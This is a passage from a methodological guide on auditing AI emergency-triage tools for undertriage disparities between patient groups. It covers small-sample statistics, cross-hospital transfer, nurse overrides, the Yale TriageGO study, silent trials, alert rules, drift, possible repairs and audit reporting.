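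Pooling hospitals can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any of them. Suppose hospital X undertriages 5% of urgent patients in every group and hospital Y undertriages 20% in every group. X sees 900 urgent patients from the majority and 100 from a minority, while Y sees 300 of each. The pooled rates are 8.8% for the majority and 16.3% for the minority. That inequality is real, because minority patients more often go to the worse hospital, but adjusting the tool's treatment of minority patients wouldn't correct it. The auditor should calculate the gap within each hospital first and then average the gaps.

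### Choosing which charts to review

Expert review makes the shortage worse, because reviewers don't know which patients were urgent until they have read the charts. If 5% of visits are urgent, they would have to read 8,000 randomly chosen charts from the small group to find 400 urgent patients. With two reviewers each spending ten minutes on every chart, this would take about 2,700 hours of combined reviewer time.

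In a targeted review, the hospital starts with the charts most likely to belong to urgent patients. Suppose the group makes 2,400 visits in a year, 120 of them urgent, and the hospital can review 400 charts. A random sample would contain about 20 urgent patients. The hospital could instead flag visits that had a high risk score or led to intensive care or a return within three days. If it flags 300 visits and 90 of them prove urgent, reviewers can read all 300 charts and a random 100 from the remaining 2,100 visits.

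The drawback is that each of those 100 charts stands for 21 visits. If reviewers find one undertriaged patient among them, the estimate for the whole year rises by 21, but it might not have risen at all if they had picked a different chart. A hospital still can't skip the unflagged visits, because a tool that missed a patient may also have kept that patient off the flagged list.

*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) describes a way to get more information from a random sample. The method uses the reviewed charts to estimate, separately for each group, how the true answer relates to the tool's score and other recorded facts. It then predicts the answer for every unreviewed patient and averages those predictions. In two audits of real data, one on health records and one on medical images, this cut the variance by about half, as much as reviewing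 twice as many charts would. A margin of error of 5 points would shrink to about 3.5.

The method assumes that the hospital chose the reviewed charts completely at random, so it can't simply be added to a targeted review. It also needs enough reviewed charts in each group. If reviewers have found only three urgent patients in a group, the method has almost no data to use.

### Borrowing strength between groups

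A hierarchical model treats the groups as related, so its estimate for a small group draws partly on data from the others. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes several versions. One of the simplest, empirical Bayes, moves each group's rate towards the average, and moves the rates of small groups furthest.

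Suppose the average undertriage rate is 11% and the true rates of different groups typically lie about 3 points from it (a standard deviation of 3). For a group with n urgent patients, the model keeps this share of the distance between the group's own rate and the average:

share kept = 3² / (3² + 979/n)

The 979 is 11 × 89, the chance variation in a single patient's result, measured in squared percentage points.

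| Urgent patients | Undertriaged | Group's own rate | Share kept | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 30% | 16% | 14% |
| 100 | 18 | 18% | 48% | 14% |
| 400 | 60 | 15% | 79% | 14% |

The model estimates an undertriage rate of 14% for all three groups. The largest group's estimate comes mostly from its own data, but the smallest group's comes mostly from the assumption that it resembles the others. If the tool fails on the smallest group's language and actually undertriages 30% of its urgent patients, the estimate misses more than four-fifths of the excess. The model's 95% range for that group, about 9% to 19%, would also exclude the true rate.

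*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found this overconfidence in simulated school test results, where a standard hierarchical model gave intervals that were too narrow. An alternative model that borrows less information between groups when they look different gave wider, more realistic intervals.

Herlihy and colleagues tested their method on samples of 5,000 hospital admissions of people with diabetes, using a model that predicts who will need to return within 30 days. The method estimated several measures much more accurately than separate calculations for each group, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value at least as often as they should. But the intervals for false negatives, the equivalent of undertriage, stayed so wide that Herlihy and colleagues judged the samples too small for a conclusion.

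A hospital can reasonably use a hierarchical model to decide which group to look at next. It shouldn't approve a tool for one group based on data from patients in other groups, and it should report the raw counts beside the model's estimates.

### Intersecting groups

Groups shrink quickly when an auditor combines traits. One of the diabetes samples of 5,000 had 2,689 women. Of these, 620 were over 80, and six of the 620 were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients. Auditors often drop such groups or merge them into "other", which hides each group's results.

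Small groups may have the most serious problems. The intensive care model that scored 0.45 for Black patients scored only 0.36 for Black women, although Roller and colleagues give no margin of error for the second figure. In Roy and colleagues' artificial data, the largest gaps were between groups defined by combinations such as race and insurance. The smallest of these groups had about three patients with the disease, so the team reported the gaps without testing them. Tiny groups also tend to produce the most extreme results by chance.

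An auditor can at least check whether two disadvantages together raise the error rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a tool undertriages 10% of younger English speakers, 13% of older English speakers and 12% of younger patients who need an interpreter. If the effects of age and needing an interpreter add up, the rate for older patients who need an interpreter should be about 15%. A rate of 24% would suggest an additional problem, perhaps that the tool can't interpret a brief, translated account of confusion.

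Suppose a hospital divides its patients into four equal groups by age and need for an interpreter. Detecting an extra 5 percentage points of undertriage among older patients who need an interpreter, beyond the separate effects of age and interpreter need, takes four times as many patients as detecting a 5-point gap between old and young. Few hospitals have that many. Millbrook's patient panel asked it to check this combination, and it would do better to read the chart of every undertriaged older patient who needed an interpreter. Ten charts can't establish a rate, but they may show a pattern, such as the interpreter arriving after triage in eight cases.

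### Testing many groups at once

Every extra group also adds another chance of a false alarm. The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, a result must have a p-value below 0.5% to count as significant, and the small group in the first example needs about 680 urgent patients instead of 400.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which Roy and colleagues use, is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an auditor reports. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. Each p-value measures how surprising a gap would be if chance were the only cause. With ten comparisons, the auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.005, the next with 0.010, the third with 0.015 and so on. The auditor then reports the last gap that meets its threshold and every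 gap ranked before it. If the three smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.009 and 0.012 and the rest are above 0.05, the auditor reports three gaps under this method and one under Bonferroni.

Equivalence tests need no correction for multiple testing if the tool has to pass for every group, because failing for one group is enough to reject it. But a fair tool with an 80% chance of passing for each of ten groups would pass for all ten only about 11% of the time. The hospital should therefore name a few groups for the formal test and treat the rest as screening, where a false alarm adds some hours of chart review but a missed problem may lead to a death.

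### Why a result may not hold at another hospital

A hospital with too few patients for a reliable local test may want to rely on results from elsewhere, but those results may not predict how well a model will perform at that hospital. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* reports an average AUROC of 0.913 for sepsis models across published studies, but an expected range of 0.660 to 0.983 in a new population.

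Differences in **case mix** partly explain why a model's performance varies between settings. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports an AUROC of 0.90 for one model in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill and the model has more trouble distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

Recording habits can matter just as much. In *Prediction across healthcare settings* (2021), Barak-Corren, Chaudhari and colleagues built models to predict admission at three US emergency departments, two for children and one general, with 288,962 visits in total. They had previously found that an order for a calcium test strongly predicted admission at one site because staff routinely ordered it for very ill patients. At another, staff measured height almost only in patients who needed chemotherapy or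 had severe eating disorders. Models moved to a different site without retraining had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.85. Retraining them on local data raised this to between 0.87 and 0.92.

Cut-offs also transfer poorly between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues needed a cut-off of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, on a scale of 0 to 100. Each site had tuned the model to its own past patients, so a score of 20 didn't mean the same thing in both places. *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* (Yang, Soltan and Clifton, 2022) compared the options for a hospital that receives a ready-made model: use it unchanged, reset the cut-off with local data, or retrain it on local data. Resetting the cut-off is the easiest change for most hospitals, but it can widen or narrow the gap between groups.

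Staffing and language affect what happens after the tool makes a recommendation. An experienced nurse may correct a poor recommendation that a new nurse would accept on a busy night. A tool may work for Spanish speakers in Miami who have staff interpreters but fail Somali speakers in Minneapolis who wait for a telephone interpreter.

Some tools do work well at other sites. Three Korean hospitals each built a triage score, and when Yu and colleagues tested each score at the other two hospitals, AUROC was between 0.885 and 0.930. The scores used age, vital signs and alertness to predict death within two days. None of these depends much on local habits, whereas Barak-Corren and colleagues' models used doctors' orders to predict doctors' decisions.

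Gaps between groups may carry over from one hospital to another less reliably than overall accuracy does. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, trained models at each of ten US hospitals to predict death and tested them at the others. They compared how often the models missed deaths among Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, taken together, and among everyone else. The median gap was 9 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ran from 4.6 to 16.8. The models missed deaths more often among minority patients in some pairs of hospitals and less often in others.

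Part of that variation is probably due to chance. Singh and colleagues ignored the direction of each gap when they calculated the median, so random error could only increase it, and one hospital had just 74 minority patients. When they combined hospitals into four regions and tested about three times as many patients at once, the median gap fell to 4 points. Random error alone would shrink by a similar proportion. Still, a hospital can't assume that a gap measured elsewhere will have the same size, or even the same direction, at its own site.

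### Separating case mix from performance

Standardisation estimates how much of a gap comes from differences in patients' conditions. Suppose a hospital divides its urgent patients by how clear their symptoms were:

| | Other patients: undertriaged | Patients who need an interpreter: undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Clear symptoms, such as chest pain | 40 of 800 (5%) | 7 of 100 (7%) |
| Vague symptoms, such as tiredness | 60 of 200 (30%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |
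| **All urgent patients** | **100 of 1,000 (10%)** | **40 of 200 (20%)** |

The raw gap is 10 points. To standardise it, the auditor applies the second group's error rates to the first group's mix of symptoms, which is 80% clear and 20% vague. This gives an error rate of 12.2% (0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 33%). With the same mix, the gap would be 2.2 points, so case mix accounts for the other 7.8 points.

With many kinds of complaint, some cells in the table will be empty for a small group. Anterior used regression to fill them. It modelled the chance of an error from the patient's group and the type of case. It then predicted that chance twice for every case, once as if the patient belonged to each group, and compared the averages. This method assumes that the group's effect is similar for every type of case, which may not be true.

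Comparisons between hospitals need the same treatment. Among patients who died within two days, nurses at one of the Korean hospitals had put 50% in the two most urgent levels, compared with 87% at another. However, 74% of these patients at the first hospital had cancer, compared with 5% at the second, and some may have come for comfort at the end of a long illness. An auditor should compare patients with and without cancer separately before blaming the nurses for the gap.

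Standardisation can adjust away the bias itself. In the interpreter example, perhaps many of the patients with "vague" symptoms had chest pain, and the nurse wrote "feels unwell" because nobody was there to translate. If so, the difference in recorded symptoms is part of the failure, and the 2.2-point gap badly understates it. Auditors should adjust for facts that were settled before the patient reached the hospital, such as age or existing cancer, and be wary of adjusting for anything staff wrote down on arrival. They should also publish both the raw gap, which shows how unequally the harm falls, and the adjusted gap, which helps to find the cause.

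### Local validation and national testing

The guidance paper *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* encourages researchers to report how performance varies between centres and between patient groups, "especially when sample sizes are large enough". That condition is sensible for drawing conclusions, but researchers should still include small groups in their tables, because later studies can add up small counts only if someone has published them.

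*From Conventional to Intelligent Triage*, a systematic review, found that most studies used past data from a single centre and that few checked performance by age, sex or other illnesses. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* couldn't combine the results of five studies of hospital admission, partly because the studies defined the outcome differently.

A shared national test could measure groups that are too small to test at any single hospital. One body would set the reference standard and define the groups, many hospitals would run the same code, and their counts would be combined. Small hospitals would benefit most, since they have the fewest patients and the least money for audits. The objection is that hospitals could treat a national pass as sufficient and not check the tool themselves, even though its cut-offs, its inputs and nurses' response to it depend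 on the hospital.

National testing is better than local testing for finding out whether a model tends to undertriage a small group. Each hospital should then check its own cut-off and calibration, test the groups it sees often, and read the charts of undertriaged patients from the groups it seldom sees.

Hospitals could also use a national test to decide how much weight to give their own results. That depends on how much true gaps vary between hospitals, which a hospital can't work out from its own records. Suppose the average gap across the country is 2 points and one hospital measures a gap of 8, with a standard error of 4. If true gaps have a standard deviation of 2 points between hospitals, the hierarchical formula puts this hospital's gap at about 3 points. If the standard deviation is 6, the estimate is about 6 points.

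## Auditing the tool in use and correcting disparities

An auditor can apply most of the measures described so far to a triage tool's recommendations alone. But a nurse assigns the final triage level, and both that level and how long patients then wait can be unequal even when the recommendations are fair.

### How a fair tool can lead to unfair care

Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups need urgent care and the tool recognises 90 in each. Nurses are free to disagree with it:

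| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends an urgent level | 90 | 90 |
| Nurse accepts that recommendation | 86 | 76 |
| Nurse moves up a patient the tool missed | 5 | 2 |
| Final level is urgent | 91 | 78 |
| **Undertriage by the tool alone** | **10%** | **10%** |
| **Undertriage after the nurse's decision** | **9%** | **22%** |

Nurses turned down 14 correct recommendations for group B and 4 for group A, but an auditor who tested only the software would miss this disparity and pass the tool.

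Nurses can also make up for an unfair tool. Suppose it identified only 80 of the 100 urgent patients in group B, but nurses accepted all 80 recommendations and moved up 12 of the 20 patients it missed. Undertriage in group B would then be 8% rather than 20%. That protection depends on nurses knowing where the tool is weak, and new nurses may not know this.

Patients with the same final level can still wait for different lengths of time. *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* found that Black, Hispanic and non-English-preferring patients at one US department waited longer for a physician after the researchers controlled for Emergency Severity Index level, age and sex. That department has a "trigger" that calls for an urgent evaluation whatever the patient's level, and staff were less likely to activate it for Black patients. A tool that only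 recommends levels would not correct either disparity.

The Yale study of patients skipping ahead in the queue covered more than 90,000 cases from 2017 to 2020. Patients on Medicaid were also more likely to have others skip ahead of them, and the same groups were more often treated in hallways. "It's not just a triage nurse being racist toward a patient," Hazar Khidir, a co-author, told Yale Daily News.

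Where staff send a patient matters too. *Investigating racial disparities within an emergency department rapid-triage system* found that, among high-acuity patients in a department with a fast track, Black patients were 40% more likely to be sent there. This is relevant to TriageGO because the share of visits at the triage levels that usually lead to a fast track rose by almost half after its launch.

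### What the hospital should record

To tell these failures apart, an auditor needs a record of each step:

| What to record | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| The level the nurse would choose before seeing the advice | Whether the advice changes decisions, and for which patients |
| The advice, predicted risk, model version and cut-offs | Whether the tool was at fault |
| The final level and the reason for any override | Whether nurses accept advice equally across groups |
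| Times of arrival, triage and first contact with a clinician | Whether the same level means the same wait |
| Free beds and staff on duty | Whether crowding explains a long wait |
| The outcome, including return visits and patients who left | Whether the decision was right |

The first row is the hardest to collect, because TriageGO's advice appears within seconds. But Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, collected similar data. According to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025), triage nurses at six emergency departments recorded whether they expected each patient to be admitted, and researchers compared their answers with a model's on 46,912 visits. The nurses identified 64.8% of the patients whom doctors later admitted, and the model identified 70.8%. A hospital worried about slowing triage could ask nurses for their own level on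 a random tenth of visits.

Researchers can also measure how advice changes a decision by asking for the decision before and after giving the advice. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* did this with doctors who had AI assistance on a chest pain case. Only 12% initially chose the right triage decision, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% chose an urgent stress test within two or three days, and 26% chose a return visit in a week. Many of the later gains in accuracy came on this question. Without the initial answers, the researchers could not have measured how much the advice contributed.

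*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists overrides, acceptances, edits and the actions that follow as the evidence to collect when staff review a tool's output. Overrides need outcomes beside them, because nurses may have good reasons to disagree more often about some patients. Suppose nurses at Millbrook first choose level 3 and the tool advises level 2:

| | English speakers | Patients who need an interpreter |
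|---|---|---|
| Tool advises level 2, nurse first chose level 3 | 200 | 50 |
| Nurse moves the patient up | 140 (70%) | 25 (50%) |
| Nurse keeps level 3 | 60 | 25 |
| Patients kept at level 3 who proved urgent | 6 (10%) | 6 (24%) |

Here the nurses overrode the advice more often for patients who needed an interpreter, and those overrides were more often wrong. If only one of the 25 had proved urgent, the extra overrides would look like good judgment.

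A very low override rate isn't reassuring either, since it may mean that nurses have stopped checking. Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage in Primary Care*, warn that badly designed explanations can increase overreliance. They recommend giving a short list of the main reasons for the tool's advice and indicating how uncertain that advice is.

### The Yale study of AI triage and equity

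*Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that AI triage can narrow a gap in real use. The study compared how well triage recognised severely ill patients at Yale before and after TriageGO was introduced.

In their economic study, Levin and colleagues describe how three emergency departments in one health system adopted the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. After excluding the 2.2% of visits in which patients left early, they had 170,723 visits from the 180 days before and after each launch.

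After the launch, the share of high-severity cases that triage recognised rose by 7.7 percentage points among Black patients and 2.4 points among white patients. These figures come from *Racial Disparity Report spotlights AI triage inequities*, a blog post by AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certificates, so a hospital should check them against the paper before relying on them. The direction of the change fits other accounts, including *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, the systematic review, which used the study in a simulation that projected fewer missed critical illnesses among some racial and ethnic minorities and patients with limited English.

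If the figures are right, Black patients gained 5.3 points more than white patients. That would narrow a starting gap of more than 5.3 points and reverse a smaller one.

A tool can always find more sick patients by rating more people urgent, but departments seem to have recognised more severe illness while rating a smaller share of visits urgent. Based on Levin and colleagues' counts, the share of visits at level 1 or 2 fell from 27.3% before the launch to 24.9% afterwards. The comparison isn't perfect, because visits rose by 9.6% and the additional patients may have been less ill. It also doesn't show how overtriage changed within each racial group.

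The study's main weakness is its design, which the systematic review rated at serious risk of bias because it compared results before and after the launches without a control group. The launches took place during and after the pandemic, when the mix of patients and staff was changing anyway. Nurses may also have improved because of the training and attention that came with a new system. Because the launches were staggered, departments still waiting for the tool could have served as controls for those already using it, which would have partly addressed the weakness.

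The researchers also had financial ties to the product. Hinson, Levin and a third author, Benjamin Steinhart, listed an affiliation with Beckman Coulter, a company in the group that sells TriageGO. Steinhart and Levin led the data analysis, and Hinson drafted the paper. Hinson and colleagues reported no external funding for the study. In a later study, Levin and colleagues disclosed that Hinson and Levin are entitled to royalties from the technology, and that two of the Yale authors had research funding from Beckman Coulter.

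None of this makes the results wrong, and developers are often the only people with the time and data to run such a study. But the data contain protected health information under Yale's control, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis. The marketing also goes further than the evidence. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health*, a page promoting a webinar, advertises the "safe reclassification" of 18.7% of mid-acuity patients. The 18.7% is the relative fall in the share of visits at level 3. Showing that the change was safe would require outcomes, in each group, for the patients moved to less urgent levels.

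The study is a good reason for hospitals to test whether AI triage narrows disparities, but it is weak evidence that the tool will do so elsewhere.

### Silent trials and staged launches

Before nurses start using the tool's advice, a hospital can run a **silent trial**, in which the tool rates real patients as they arrive but staff who make triage decisions don't see the ratings. The auditor later compares the ratings with the triage levels nurses assigned and with the patients' outcomes.

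*The silent trial* shows how this testing can catch a failing model before doctors use its predictions. The researchers had built a model to predict whether a swollen kidney in an infant came from an obstruction. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The infants' ages, the proportions of left and right kidneys affected, and the image format all differed from the development data. After the team corrected for these differences, AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

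The team on an NHS chest X-ray project used the same approach, which they called "shadow mode". According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the results helped the team choose settings and prepare the safety documents that English health organisations need before using such software.

A silent trial also helps a fairness audit by measuring current care and the tool on the same patients, which gives the hospital its baseline, and by producing outcomes that the tool's advice hasn't affected. But it can't show how nurses will respond to the advice or whether patients will do better. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials as a step towards testing the effect on patients, ideally in a randomised trial.

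*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals deploy AI, notes that silent evaluation in healthcare has no formal guidance and that studies differ in how they describe and report it. The protocol for a silent trial should at least specify its length and what happens if the hidden tool flags someone in danger. A trial may be too short to detect disparities affecting small groups, since five months in the 60,000-visit department described earlier would reliably reveal only a gap of 18 points or more.

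A staged launch can then show the tool's advice to nurses. A health system with several departments can randomise the order in which they start and use the departments still waiting as a comparison. A single department can switch the advice on and off at random from day to day, as the English trusts did with X-ray prioritisation. A cautious first stage would show only advice to raise a patient's urgency, which limits new undertriage but may increase crowding. Advice to lower urgency is more dangerous and would be tested later.

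### A worked alert rule

Once the tool is live, the hospital needs a rule for distinguishing a real widening of the gap between groups from chance variation. Alamoudi and colleagues give the example of a 5% limit on the gap in sensitivity, with any breach triggering a model review and corrective action. This limit is easy to understand, but it works badly if a hospital checks it every month.

Millbrook sees about 17 urgent patients a month who need an interpreter. If the tool and nurses undertriage 10% of them, the same rate as for everyone else, they will still undertriage three or more of the 17 by chance in about a quarter of months. Three of 17 is 17.6%, so Millbrook would get around three false alarms a year for this group alone, and staff would soon ignore them.

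A better rule waits for more patients and allows for chance. Every six months, Millbrook could count the urgent patients in the group (n) and take the undertriage rate among all other patients in the same period (p). It would raise an alert if the number of undertriaged patients in the group reached:

n × p + 2 × √[n × p × (1 − p)]

With 100 urgent patients and a 10% rate elsewhere, that is 10 + 2 × 3, or 16. Replacing the 2 with a 3 gives a second, more serious alert at 19. At 16, staff would read the charts. At 19, the chief medical officer's 14 days to respond would begin. The chance of each alert in a six-month period depends on the group's true undertriage rate:

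| True undertriage rate in the group | Chance of reaching 16 | Chance of reaching 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no gap) | 4% | 0.5% |
| 15% | 43% | 16% |
| 20% | 87% | 64% |

If Millbrook checks ten groups twice a year, it can expect about one false alert a year. A true 5-point gap has less than a 50% chance of causing an alert in any one period, but about a 90% chance over two years. Because p is calculated from the same six months, a bad winter that raises undertriage for everyone doesn't look like a widening gap. Millbrook therefore still needs a separate limit on overall undertriage.

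Six months is too long to leave a serious fault, so Millbrook also needs faster checks. Every week, it can check how often the tool recommends each level, how often nurses accept the advice, how many inputs are missing and how long patients wait. These checks use every visit, not only the urgent ones. Any death or unexpected transfer to intensive care after a level 4 or 5 rating should lead to an immediate chart review.

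### Drift

Drift means that a model's inputs, patients or accuracy change over time. It can happen when a department buys new oximeters, a nearby clinic closes, or an update to the record system leaves a field blank. It can also happen when a provider replaces the language model behind a product without changing the product's name.

Drift can harm one group while overall accuracy barely changes. Suppose a hospital starts recording past illnesses through an online form. Patients who can't read the form arrive with empty histories, and a model that treats an empty history as a sign of good health lowers their priority. If these patients make up 3% of visits, the hospital's overall accuracy will hardly change.

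The tool's own success causes a subtler problem. Suppose it correctly predicts that 40% of certain patients will need intensive care unless staff treat them quickly, and quick treatment cuts the risk to 20%. Nurses follow the advice for 90% of these patients in group A and 50% in group B:

- Group A: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 22% need intensive care
- Group B: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30% need intensive care

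The tool's prediction of 40% was right for both groups, but group B benefited less from how nurses used it. An auditor who compares the prediction with these outcomes will wrongly conclude that the tool exaggerates risk, especially for group A. Retraining the tool on these outcomes would create a feedback loop, giving similar patients a lower priority in future.

No advice affected the records from the silent trial, so the hospital should keep them as a fixed test for later versions of the tool, although they will become outdated as patients and treatments change. Blinded expert review of new cases also avoids the influence of the advice. Hiding the advice at random for a small share of borderline patients gives the cleanest comparison, but it needs ethical approval and becomes harder to defend as evidence grows that the advice helps.

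### Choosing a repair

When an auditor finds a disparity, the hospital should look for its cause before choosing a repair such as retraining the model or training the nurses. The model may have learned from a bad label, or nurses may be rejecting its good advice, and a repair aimed at one of these problems won't fix the other.

| Repair | How it works | Evidence | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
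| **Better label** | The model learns to predict need in place of costs or past triage levels | Cut the excess illness of Black patients at a given score by 84% in the cost-based algorithm | Usually only the provider can do it, and the new label may be biased too |
| **More data** | The model sees more patients from the group, or fuller records | Little effect in a test of missing medical histories | Takes time, and teaches a bad label more thoroughly |
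| **Recalibration** | Predicted risks move to match observed rates | Narrowed calibration gaps by sex and age in Boston records | May leave the gap in undertriage |
| **Lower cut-off for everyone** | More patients in every group get urgent levels | Similar changes roughly doubled the share of the most urgent men found in German ambulance data | More overtriage and crowding |
| **Different cut-offs by group** | The tool rates one group urgent at a lower predicted risk | Mostly simulations | Legal risk, and reliance on accurate group labels |
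| **Staff training** | Nurses learn where they or the tool go wrong | Little direct evidence on fairness | Takes staff time, and the effect may fade |
| **Restricted use** | Nurses triage some patients without the tool | Depends on how well nurses do alone | Those patients lose any benefit from the tool |
| **Withdrawal** | The hospital returns to its old process | Depends on the hospital's baseline | Undertriage may rise |

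Using a better label is the correction with the strongest evidence because it removes an error at its source. The benefit of adding data depends on what was missing. In *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, Teeple, Smith and colleagues studied gaps in the lists of medical problems that an emergency triage model uses. The gaps had only a small effect on the model's performance, and the effect was slightly larger for white patients. Filling in those lists would therefore have done little to improve the model's performance for Black patients. Hinson and Levin were among the researchers, so this study isn't independent of TriageGO's developers either.

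Some corrections apply to the model itself. Shin and colleagues found that training their Boston models under a fairness constraint, or adjusting the predictions afterwards, largely preserved the models' modest ability to rank patients (an initial AUROC of about 0.75). Adjusting the predictions changed the predicted risks of different groups by different amounts, and sometimes in opposite directions. A hospital should ask to see the changes for each group before accepting the correction, because some groups' predicted risks may have gone down.

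Training is the obvious remedy when nurses treat the same advice differently. In Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*, Sax, who led the Californian study of nurses' errors, suspects that giving triage staff better clinical data would reduce errors and could make decisions fairer. This is plausible but still a prediction. A hospital that relies on training should measure override rates and undertriage by group before and after the training, as it would for a software change.

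Restricting or withdrawing the tool helps only if nurses make fewer errors without it. If nurses alone would undertriage 10% of patients who need an interpreter, and the rate with the tool is 14%, the hospital should stop using the tool for those patients immediately. Nurses also need to keep practising triage without the tool, or they may get worse at it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found limited direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

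### Different cut-offs for different groups

A serious argument for separate cut-offs is that they can correct for a tool that underestimates risk in a minority group. Suppose a score of 12% for a minority patient means the same true risk as a score of 20% for anyone else. With a single cut-off of 20%, minority patients would have to be sicker than others to be triaged as urgent. Lowering their cut-off to 12% would let them qualify at the same true risk as everyone else.

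It can also be much cheaper than lowering the cut-off for everyone. In this invented example, 1,000 majority patients and 100 minority patients need urgent care:

| | Majority patients undertriaged | Minority patients undertriaged | Additional patients overtriaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off of 20% | 100 (10%) | 18 (18%) | |
| One cut-off of 12% | 60 (6%) | 10 (10%) | 900 |
| 20% for the majority, 12% for the minority | 100 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 60 |

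Millbrook counts one undertriage as ten overtriages. Lowering the cut-off for everyone prevents 48 undertriages, equivalent to 480 overtriages, but adds 900 overtriages. Lowering it only for the minority prevents 8 undertriages, equivalent to 80 overtriages, and adds 60. Separate cut-offs therefore result in less total harm and greater equality.

A race-based cut-off risks being disparate treatment in the US and direct discrimination in Europe. There is a related ethical objection: two patients with the same symptoms and the same score can get different triage levels because of their race, and the one who waits longer may fairly ask why. On average, the same score does mean different things in the two groups, but this won't be true of every patient. Some members of the minority group have full records and accurate readings, and the tool may already judge them correctly.

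Separate cut-offs by race also raise practical problems. The tool would need each patient's race at triage, when staff may have to guess it. Recorded race is least reliable for people of mixed background, who would also have no obvious cut-off. A correction that suits one version of the tool may be wrong for the next. Medicine also has a poor record with such adjustments. For years, American laboratories used a kidney function formula that raised Black patients' results, which made their kidneys look healthier and delayed transplants for some of them.

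Age is different because nurses already apply different limits for heart rate and breathing to infants and adults. An age-specific cut-off with a clinical reason extends that practice, but it still needs a check that it doesn't simply move older patients down the queue.

A hospital should use separate cut-offs by race only to analyze the tool, not to triage patients. The analysis shows how many patients the single cut-off harms, and the hospital can then look for the reason and correct for it in every patient it affects. For example, if the tool underestimates risk in patients with few past visits on record, a lower cut-off for all of them would help many minority patients and also a white patient who has just moved to the area. This correction will miss some of the disparity, and it may need its own legal review if the hospital chose it because of race, but it follows the source of the error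 more closely than a cut-off based on race would.

Recalibration by race needs the same scrutiny, even when it is called a technical adjustment. If a vendor raises a minority patient's predicted risk from 12% to 20% and keeps a single cut-off of 20%, the patient gets the same triage level as under a separate 12% cut-off.

### What an audit report should disclose

A reader of the report should be able to see what the auditor tested, how sure the results are and what the hospital did about them. The report should include:

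- the tool's version, inputs and cut-offs, and the dates of the audit
- the protocol, with any later changes and the reasons for them
- the number of urgent patients in each group, how many were missing a group label or an outcome, and the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect
- undertriage and overtriage by group under both reference standards, with margins of error, for the nurse alone, the tool and the final level
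- how often nurses accepted advice to raise or lower urgency in each group, and how long patients at each level waited
- results that remain unresolved, listed as such
- the hospital's decision, the person responsible and the deadline
- who paid for the audit, and any ties between the auditor and the provider

The hospital's board and the managers who can change or stop the tool should get the full report. Triage nurses need a short version that lists the patient groups for whom the tool is unreliable, since nurses can act on it the same day. The provider needs enough detail to reproduce the fault, within the limits of privacy law. Regulators should receive whatever local law requires. The patient panel should see the results before publication and be able to attach its own comments.

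Hospitals should also publish a summary, with very small counts removed. A hospital that publishes only good results gives other hospitals a false picture of the tool, and patients have an interest in knowing how well it works for people like them. Managers may reasonably worry that a published disparity will invite lawsuits or frighten patients away. Publishing the disparity together with the repair and a date for the next test is a fair compromise.

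A yearly audit is a sensible minimum, but some events should trigger a new one sooner:

- The provider changes the model, its training data or its instructions, or the hospital changes a cut-off.
- The hospital changes an important input, such as its oximeters, its record system or its registration questions.
- The tool starts to serve a new department or a noticeably different population.
- The hospital changes who does triage, opens a fast track or reorganises its beds.
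- A gap reaches the second alert level.
- A patient dies or suffers serious harm after a low-urgency rating and the chart review points to the tool or to how staff used it.
- The hospital makes a repair.

The new audit can be narrower than the first. After a change of oximeter, the auditor might test only the readings, the advice and undertriage among patients with breathing problems. Alamoudi and colleagues recommend version control and audit logs, which make a narrow audit possible by showing exactly which patients each version rated. After a repair, the auditor should test every group again on new patients, since a change that helps one group may move another further back in the queue.
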